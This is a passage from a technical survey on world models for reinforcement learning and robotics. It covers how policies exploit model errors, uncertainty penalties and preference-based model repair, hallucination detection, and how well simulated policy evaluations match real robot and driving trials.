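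A policy can still exploit a model error when every rollout lasts only a few steps, because a critic estimates the return after the last step, which keeps the effective horizon long. In the maze, one rollout can start beside the wall and step through the false gap, while another starts on the far side and moves towards the exit. The critic learns from the second rollout that the far side is valuable, so the policy learns to prefer the gap in the first.

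Lowering γ shortens the effective horizon, and Jiang and colleagues recommended this in 2015 for models trained on little data. But the guarantee concerns discounted return, which may not be what the user cares about. With γ = 0.9, the real 40-step route to the exit is worth 0.015 and the imagined 15-step route through the gap is worth 0.21. The robot still heads for the gap and never gets out, but its loss in discounted return falls from 0.67 to 0.015 because an exit 40 steps away is now worth so little.

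### Penalties for disagreement

Another approach is to make the policy avoid transitions the model is uncertain about. Developers train an *ensemble*, a set of copies of the dynamics model that start from different random points. The copies should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but they have more freedom to differ where data are scarce.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two methods from 2020 that use this. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward,

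```
r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)
```

where u is the ensemble's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL stops the rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold. In the maze, if the robot crosses the false gap at step 10, a penalty of a little over 0.2 makes the real route look better again.

The same penalty would also make the robot avoid a real gap that the driver never used. More seriously, it works only if the copies' predictions differ. On the Wall task in the previous section, the training data gave the wrong scale for the agent's positions. Five models trained on those data would probably learn the same wrong scale and make similar predictions, so the penalty would be small exactly where the planner exploited the error.

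### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4 doesn't estimate uncertainty for this purpose. Hafner and colleagues instead keep a frozen copy of the policy from before imagination training, when it had only learned to imitate human players, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. In words, the policy's loss is

```
  0.5 × average of ln π(a|s) over actions that did worse than the critic expected
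− 0.5 × average of ln π(a|s) over actions that did at least as well
+ 0.3 × average of KL[ π ‖ π_prior ]
```

The first two lines make successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, using only the sign of the difference from the critic's estimate. As a side effect, a greatly overestimated reward has no more direct influence on an action's update than a slightly overestimated one.

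The third safeguard is a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that pulls the policy towards recorded behaviour. Hafner and colleagues chose the direction of the divergence to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. If human players choose an action 0.1% of the time and the new policy chooses it half the time, the penalty is 2.76 nats in this direction and 0.69 nats in the opposite direction. The chosen direction therefore penalises the policy more heavily for relying on actions that players hardly ever took, whose effects the model had the least chance to learn.

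The pull acts on each decision separately, so it doesn't stop a policy from drifting away gradually. A divergence of 0.05 nats per step is small, but it adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 steps, which is 50 seconds of Minecraft. By then the agent could be in situations that don't appear in the players' recordings. A strong pull also limits how much the policy can improve on the players.

Imagination training raised Dreamer 4's success rates with the pull in place, so the agent can evidently still improve under it. It is unclear how much exploitation the pull prevents, because the Minecraft comparison of six agents doesn't isolate its effect.

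### Repairing the model with preferences

All of these safeguards leave the world model's mistakes in place. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting them with human judgements. Their method, RENEW, asks people which of two imagined transitions is more realistic, a question they can answer without knowing how to solve the maze. It works in rounds:

1. Measure how much an ensemble of three models disagrees about each starting state.
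2. Choose starting states more often where the disagreement is larger, and sample imagined transitions from them.
3. Ask which transition in each pair is more realistic.
4. Adjust the model to make the preferred transition more likely, and repeat.

The training objective comes from the preference learning that developers use for language models, with the world model in place of the reward model:

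```
P(σ⁰ preferred to σ¹) = 1 / (1 + exp( ℓ(σ¹) − ℓ(σ⁰) ))
```

where ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the transitions in σ.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues pretrained models on small mazes, with 500 recorded transitions for each ensemble member, and then used 1,600 preference labels. For comparison, they also chose the starting states uniformly. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs:

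| Maze | Pretrained | Uniform choice | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Preferences clearly repaired many errors. RENEW's advantage over uniform choice is less certain in the two larger mazes, where the confidence intervals overlap. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 labels with uniform choice raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. But uniform choice did better in the standard setting on two simple continuous control tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that ensemble disagreement is a noisier guide to error there.

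In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied every label, so the results don't show how well the method handles mistakes in human labels or works with video. Preferences are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch. It took about a million labels to reach an accuracy comparable to training on 1,000 real transitions.

The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, but did not test whether a policy trained in the repaired models would still exploit their errors. With 94.9% of transitions correct, a 15-step path would be entirely correct about 46% of the time if the errors were spread at random, but a planner searching for shortcuts would choose wrong transitions more often than chance. Even one confidently wrong transition keeps δ near 1, so repairing most of the errors hardly changes the theoretical guarantee.

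RENEW may also miss the errors about which the model is most confident, because it only checks where the ensemble disagrees. Even where the ensemble does disagree, if the model always predicts that the robot passes through the wall, both sampled transitions contain the same error. The comparison is then a tie, which RENEW discards by default.

### Can a video world model signal its own errors?

Ensemble penalties and RENEW both depend on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. Uncertainty is harder to estimate for large video models, because training several copies of a model with billions of parameters is usually too expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error that require only one model.

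Hansen and Wang (2026) tested three such signals in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks. They found that it could redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, fail to respond to the action, or predict an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

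The signals need no labels and no extra training:

- **Round trip:** decode the predicted latent state into a picture, encode the picture again, and measure how far the result is from the original.
- **Instability:** measure how much the predicted frame changes from one denoising pass to the next.
- **Disagreement between seeds:** repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure the spread.

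Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout accuracy had an absolute value of about 0.80.

That is good evidence that the signals can identify recorded sequences the model will predict badly. But some of the correlation may reflect differences between the 200 tasks, and a signal that finds hard tasks won't necessarily find the bad step in a rollout. Each signal also has an obvious weakness. A clear image of the wrong place can pass the round-trip check, and different seeds should disagree when a monster is equally likely to turn left or right, even if the model is correct.

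Hansen and Wang also used the round-trip signal to choose what data to collect. On ten new tasks, they picked trajectories with a high signal, ran them in the simulator, and finetuned the model on 50 trajectories per task. The table compares this method with other sources of data. The middle column shows how much more accurate the rollouts were than repeating the last frame, and the last column shows a planner's score with the model, from 0 to 1.

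| Data for finetuning | Rollout accuracy (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the warning signal | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

The signal led to more useful data than random actions did, without needing an expert. Data from random actions improved the rollouts by 15 dB, but the planner did worse than before. The planning scores are noisy because each task had only three episodes, but they are another reason not to judge a repair by image quality alone. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, but leave open whether this holds for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

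### Confidence maps for robot video

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a video model with an added network, C³, that uses the model's internal features to estimate the probability that each small part of a frame is accurate, meaning within a chosen distance of the truth. One version is trained to minimize the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the part is accurate and 0 if it isn't. An estimate of 0.9 gives a score of 0.01 if the part is accurate and 0.81 if it isn't. The average score is lowest when q equals the true probability.

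On held-out robot videos, the confidence estimates were well calibrated. Parts given 90% confidence were accurate about 90% of the time. In one example, the model generated a nonexistent green object in the robot's gripper, and the confidence map marked it as doubtful.

Calibration alone doesn't make the map useful for finding errors. If 95% of all parts are accurate, a network that outputs 95% confidence everywhere is perfectly calibrated but can't locate any hallucinations. The correlation between confidence and error is more informative, and it was weak, at −0.373 for a version with one fixed error threshold and −0.172 for a version that accepts any threshold.

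In a third version, which sorts errors into size classes, confidence was higher where the error was larger. Mei and colleagues attribute this to too few training examples of large errors. When they capped the largest class boundary at 0.2, the correlation between confidence and error became −0.130. A planner is most likely to exploit large errors, even though they may be rare in recorded data.

Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot under unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting or a skeleton in the background, and the maps marked the degraded regions as uncertain. They report good calibration in these conditions too, but their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit for such methods in general. For closed models, *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) estimates uncertainty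 without access to the model's internals, but according to Mei and colleagues it gives only one overall confidence value, which can't show where in a video the error is.

### When uncertainty falls and the error stays

The clearest evidence of confident errors comes from smaller models with the Dreamer family's recurrent design. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained these models on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot. They added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state, and compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the simulator's results for the same actions.

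When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's predictions disagreed at first. The imagined trajectory then tended to move towards states that were common in the training data, even when the real system did not. The five networks had been trained on many examples of those states, so their disagreement fell while the error remained high. For example, if the real cheetah stumbles, the model may predict that it recovers its normal stride, and the networks then agree about everything that follows.

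Berger and colleagues call this an attractor, and they describe their plots of it as observations rather than definitive findings. They also found that the model can overestimate the return when the familiar states have high rewards. This is likely after successful training, because a good policy fills the data with high-reward behaviour.

Given this result, penalties based on disagreement at the current step are less effective. MOPO would penalise the first few steps and then count the high rewards that follow. MOReL would do better if disagreement in the first steps exceeded its threshold, because it would end the rollout there.

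A warning about one predicted state should therefore also apply to the states predicted from it. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) builds a model that gives every predicted state an uncertainty estimate, which accumulates along the rollout. Policy training and action choice both give less weight to predictions with more accumulated uncertainty. The paper reports that the accumulated uncertainty detected drifting rollouts on four types of world model, while earlier uncertainty measures barely changed or changed in the wrong direction.

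Alrasheed and colleagues propose correcting the prediction as the model makes it. They move the suspicious parts of the latent state towards valid states and keep the rest fixed. Errors are harder to catch by scoring the predicted state alone when that state is ordinary but doesn't follow from the agent's action.

Training the warning signal on the world model's known mistakes can also help. *HaWMPO* (2026) has the world model generate video from recorded actions, compares each eight-frame segment with the real footage, and trains a separate network to predict how unreliable a segment is. That network receives the actions as well as the video, so it can learn to detect plausible outcomes that don't match the actions. The recordings include failed attempts, and the paper notes that a failed task doesn't imply a hallucination.

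These estimates still need testing on behaviour chosen by a search. In the previous section's Wall experiments, novelty measures barely separated the planner's failing plans from its successful ones. Training against a reliability score also rewards a policy for finding hallucinations that the score misses, so developers have to compare the score with real outcomes again after training.

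## Do verdicts reached inside a world model hold in the real world?

Real robot trials are slow, because someone has to reset the scene after each one, and some are dangerous. A world model could replace many of them if its verdicts agreed with reality. To find out, developers run the same policies in both:

1. Set up a real scene, record it with the robot's cameras, and write an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl".
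2. Start the world model from the recorded images. The policy chooses its actions from the frames that the model generates.
3. Run the same policy on the real robot from the same scene.
4. Mark both runs as successes or failures, and repeat with more scenes and policies.

The pairing matters because a simulated car could brake hard exactly as often as the real one, but in the wrong places. Waabi, a self-driving company, describes a looser test that compares overall statistics, such as how often cars brake hard in simulation and in reality. The company considers this test a useful general indication, but too weak to establish whether a simulator can reveal a driving system's specific faults.

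### Google DeepMind's test with Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports a comparison based on more than 1,600 real trials. The team finetuned Veo 2, a video generator, on robot data. The finetuned model takes the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the frames that should follow. The robot has two arms and four cameras (overhead, side and one on each wrist). The model generates all four views together, which helps when one camera can't see the gripper.

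The policies were eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a network that turns images and an instruction into arm movements. They attempted five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in Spanish. Each imagined episode lasted 8 seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

In these ordinary scenes, the model largely preserved the real ranking of the eight policies. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones but were too low. A developer could therefore use the results to choose between policies, but not to estimate how often the chosen policy will fail.

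The team then tested unfamiliar scenes. An image editor changed the overhead picture, another version of Veo filled in the other three views, and the policy ran in the edited scene. The team tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. People then recreated the scenes on a real table as closely as they could.

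For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the background more, and the new object the most. Across the kinds of change, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only four kinds of change, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were again too low.

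The videos also helped explain failures. When the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead. Many failures with new objects were of this kind, a pattern that a success rate alone would not have revealed.

The team also compared five of the policies with each other under each kind of change. The predictions were better for backgrounds and distractions than for new objects, where every policy did badly and there was little difference to predict.

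### What a rank violation measures

The team's other measure was the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which penalises a model for putting policies in the wrong order:

```
violation(i, j) = |real_i − real_j|   if the model orders i and j wrongly
                = 0                   otherwise

MMRV = average over i of the largest violation(i, j)
```

Suppose three policies have these success rates:

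| Policy | Real | Predicted | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The model correctly ranks A first but reverses B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. The MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 ≈ 0.07, which is low. The correlation is high, at 0.88, but as with probes, it ignores scale and offset. A developer could not tell from these two numbers that the model predicted a 50% success rate for A, whose real rate is 90%.

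The MMRV for the best policy under the four kinds of change was 0.06. A value above zero means at least one pair of conditions was ranked in the wrong order. With four conditions, a single reversed pair whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would produce 0.06.

Both measures can also look good when the model can't rank the policies a developer would consider. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 0.10, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the model predicts 0.10, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The model has reversed the order of the three good policies, but the correlation is 0.94 and the MMRV is 0.06. The one bad policy produces nearly all of the correlation, so it makes sense to recalculate both measures without it.

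### Dangerous scenes and an object from nowhere

The team also searched for unsafe behaviour. A language model helped to select scenes that contained a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and in which the danger couldn't be recognised from the instruction alone. (If an instruction is obviously dangerous, a filter can reject it without any simulation.)

In one scene, the imagined robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a human hand on its way to the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

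This is good evidence that the model can find real hazards, but it doesn't show how many hazards the model misses. To estimate that, the team would also have to build a random sample of the scenes in which the model predicted safe behaviour.

Some of the generated videos were plainly wrong. In one, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The paper reports that contact is still difficult to model, particularly with small objects, and that consistent rollouts of a minute or more are not yet possible. The results therefore don't cover long tasks, in which such errors have more time to accumulate.

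A human scorer may notice when an object appears from nowhere and discount the episode. The team wants to replace human scorers with a vision-language model, which might miss this, especially if it is given only a few frames.

### WorldGym, WorldEval and Ctrl-World

Three other papers make similar claims for systems with quite different designs. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) presented the first version of WorldGym. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a large video generator, and *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapted a smaller one.

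| System | Video model | What the model receives from the policy | Camera views | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's system | Veo 2 | Future robot poses | 4 | People |
| WorldGym, first version | Transformer trained on robot and simulator data | Raw action values | 1 | GPT-4o |
| WorldEval | Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | The policy's internal features | 1 | Gemini 2.0 |
| Ctrl-World | Stable Video Diffusion, 1.5 billion parameters | Actions, converted to arm poses | 3 | People |

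The first version of *WorldGym* took its reference success rates from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, so it didn't test against reality. The later version (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) started from images of real robots and compared the policies OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X. A PaperNotes summary gives the correlation with real success as 0.78.

The ranking of policies can depend on how the world model generates its frames. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated WorldGym's test on 17 tasks with five other world models. With only two sampling steps, Octo ranked above OpenVLA in the models that the paper calls reconstruction-only, the reverse of their real order. The ranking in the paper's two "temporal" models still matched the real one.

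To test WorldEval, Li and colleagues ran four policies on a real two-armed robot, with more than 1,000 trials in total. On the three tasks for which they also built a physics simulation, WorldEval had an average correlation of 0.942 with real success and an MMRV of 0.044. The physics simulation did worse on both measures, at 0.411 and 0.261.

Unusually, WorldEval takes as input the features that the policy network computes just before it outputs an action, rather than the action itself. When Li and colleagues replaced these features with a more common encoding of the actions, the correlation went from 0.939 to −0.862, so the better policies mostly looked worse. This result and the effect of sampling steps show that a successful validation applies to one configuration of a world model. Changing the action encoding or speeding up the generation requires a new validation.

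The internal features also make WorldEval's agreement with real-world results harder to interpret. They might identify which policy is acting, and the model could then generate better videos for policies it associates with success, without predicting the effect of each movement. Li and colleagues provide some evidence against this by showing that the model reproduces both successes and failures of the same policy.

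The WorldEval paper also proposes using its world model as a safety detector. When a badly trained policy made the real robot raise both arms straight up, the generated video collapsed into a mosaic. The paper suggests that the policy's features may have been too poorly learned for the model to use. If so, the collapse shows that the input was unfamiliar, not that the model predicted danger. A dangerous movement that looks ordinary, such as reaching towards someone's hand, might therefore produce no mosaic.

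Guo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on DROID, a collection of about 95,600 robot recordings, about 19,000 of them failures. They found that predicting the wrist camera's view as well as the outside views greatly reduced hallucinations during contact. With a single outside camera, an object could snap into the gripper before anything had touched it.

*Ctrl-World* reports that its world model ranks policies accurately. *AnyRank* (2026) provides an outside test. It used the model's rollouts from 40 random scenes as a first guess at the ranking of seven policies, and compared that ranking with real results from RoboArena, a network of evaluators who use the same robot platform. The correlation was high across all seven policies, but without PG-Bin, Ctrl-World predicted the order of the other six poorly.

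The invented example with one bad policy shows the same pattern. Twenty real trials per policy didn't give a strong ranking of those six either, so Ctrl-World's weak ranking may be due to the policies performing similarly.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a much better result for RoboArena policies. Its world model reached a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 on six policies with 90 sessions each. But the model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy didn't react to generated frames. If the actions came from the real sessions, as the description suggests, they may have revealed the outcome, since a robot that opens its gripper and reaches down again, for example, has probably just missed the object. In that case, the method would also need a real run before it could predict anything.

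### Policies unlike the ones tested

Developers usually want a verdict on a new policy, but validation tests cover only old ones. A world model may match real results for those policies and still misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or benefits from an artifact of the model.

Google DeepMind's study doesn't answer this question. All eight policies were versions of one model trained on human demonstrations. The edited scenes tested them in new surroundings, but none had trained inside Veo, so none could have learned its errors.

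The first WorldGym paper includes a small test of unfamiliar behaviour. Quevedo and colleagues first evaluated OpenVLA, which had supplied some of the world model's training data, and then added random noise to its actions:

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
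| OpenVLA, Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model underestimated the familiar policy and overestimated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unlike its training data, but that it preserves the ranking of the policies.

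The rankings hold within each group of policies but not between groups. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, ordinary OpenVLA succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% of the time in the world model. The least noisy of the three noisy policies succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model, so a developer who relied on the world model would choose the worse policy. The MMRV is zero for the three noisy policies alone and rises to about 0.29 when ordinary OpenVLA is added. The standard error on the 50% figure is 15 points, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the 41-point overestimate probably isn't.

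Noise is also a mild challenge compared with a policy trained inside the model, because training pushes the policy to find and exploit the model's mistakes, as happened with the fireball-dodging agent in *VizDoom*.

Overestimates are worse than underestimates like Veo's, because a developer who relies on an overestimate may put a bad policy on a robot. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were, though it had only five real rollouts for each task and policy.

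*DreamTrue* (2026) traces much of this optimism to failed grasps. In its comparison with a conventional simulator, the baseline world model's predictions followed the line

```
predicted = 0.919 × true + 0.087
```

On this line, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time is predicted to succeed 91% of the time, while one that succeeds 10% of the time is predicted to succeed 18% of the time. The baseline often showed the task completed even when the gripper had missed. Additional training on counterfactual actions reduced the average error in predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A policy that learns to rely on imagined grasps falls at the low-success end of this line, where the baseline's error is largest.

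Researchers could test the objection directly by training a policy inside the world model, saving it at regular intervals, and running every saved version both in the model and on a real robot. If the predicted success rate keeps rising while the real one levels off or falls, the policy is learning the model's errors. The comparison should include versions from late in training, when the policy has had the most opportunity to find those errors.

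Some existing work partly answers this question. Guo and colleagues had people select successful rollouts in Ctrl-World, finetuned a policy on them, and report that its success improved by 44.7% on tasks with new objects and instructions. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning inside WorldGym, tested it on real robot arms, and reports gains.

Gains of this kind show that training in a world model can help, but the model's verdict on the trained policy may no longer be accurate. A policy's real success rate could rise from 40% to 60% while the model predicts 95%.

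The judge can be wrong as well. *World-Gymnast* collects five judgments of each rollout from a vision-language model and takes the majority, which reduces random errors. But if the judge always mistakes a gripper hovering over a cup for a grasp, five votes are no better than one, and a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to hover instead of grasping the cup.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

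Developers can avoid much of this problem by running some real trials of the new policy itself. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how to combine a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. Their estimate of the real success rate is

```
estimate = average of all the simulated results
         + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials
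```

Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The developer picks 50 of those scenes at random, builds them, and runs the real robot. In these 50 scenes, the policy succeeds 60% of the time in reality and 42% in simulation. The simulator underestimates success by 18 points, so the estimated real success rate across all 1,000 scenes is 40 + 18 = 58%.

The second term removes the simulator's bias on average, whatever its cause, so the method also works for a policy that exploits the simulator. The scenes for the real trials must be a random sample, because a developer who builds only the easy ones will get the wrong correction. The real trials must also use the policy being evaluated, because a correction measured on an earlier version may be wrong for the current one.

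Badithela and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval, which is valid for any number of trials. How much the simulation narrows the interval depends on how often the simulator and the real robot agree about individual scenes. Suppose both succeed half the time, and they agree in a share *a* of the scenes. If there are many more simulated than real trials, the variances are roughly

```
real trials alone:      0.25 / n
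with the correction:    (1 − a) / n
```

where n is the number of real trials. With 75% agreement, the simulation is no help at all. With 80%, the variance falls by a fifth, which is worth about 20% of the real trials. With 95%, it falls by four fifths.

A simulator could reproduce every policy's success rate exactly, and so rank the policies correctly, yet be wrong about which scenes each policy succeeds in. Its correlation across policies would be perfect, but it would save no real trials. Studies that validate a world model should therefore report how often paired trials agree, as well as the correlation and the MMRV.

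In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials. They used physics simulators, so the reduction with a video model like Veo or Ctrl-World is unknown. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to improve on real trials alone.

The method estimates an average, which is little help in assessing rare accidents. If a policy does something dangerous in one scene out of 1,000, fifty real trials have a 95% chance of missing it. The simulation might show the accident, but the paired trials would provide almost no evidence about whether it would also happen in the real world.

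### The Waymo World Model

The Waymo World Model is mainly meant to simulate rare events. Waymo (2026) announced it in February as an adaptation of Genie 3 for driving that can simulate situations such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. It generates camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars use. Engineers can change the car's driving, the road layout and the behaviour of other traffic, or describe a scene in words.

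The announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out, and no public validation seems to have appeared since. Waymo may well have tested the model internally, but outsiders can't tell how often its verdicts match real driving. This is worth checking because Genie 3 has known difficulties with long simulations and with several agents at once.

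Academic work doesn't show how often any deployed world model produces artifacts. *WM-Cov* (2026) studies how to choose tests in generated driving scenes and when to reject misleading ones, but it doesn't measure that rate.

Waymo could run paired tests of ordinary driving fairly easily. It could start simulations from the first seconds of recorded drives that the model hasn't seen, let the same driving software take over, and compare each result with the recording. Waabi recommends this kind of comparison, though as a competitor it has an interest in how people judge simulators.

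Such tests would provide less evidence about elephants. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that driving world models often do well on familiar data but degrade sharply on unfamiliar data. It calls for tests in new cities, with other sensor arrangements and in rare interactions, along with statistics on failures while the system is driving.

Waymo argues that Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of video about unusual events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. This is plausible for what an elephant looks like, but less convincing for lidar, which ordinary video doesn't contain. The model learned to generate lidar in later training for Waymo's sensors, so if no Waymo car has encountered an elephant, the simulated laser returns from one are an extrapolation.

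Waymo could partly test its model by withholding a rare event that its cars have recorded, such as a flooded street, from training, then checking whether the model predicts it correctly. For events with no recordings, a simulated crash is more useful than a simulated success. Engineers can investigate the cause of a crash and perhaps reproduce part of it on a test track, as Google DeepMind did with its props. A simulated car driving safely past the elephant gives them nothing comparable to check.
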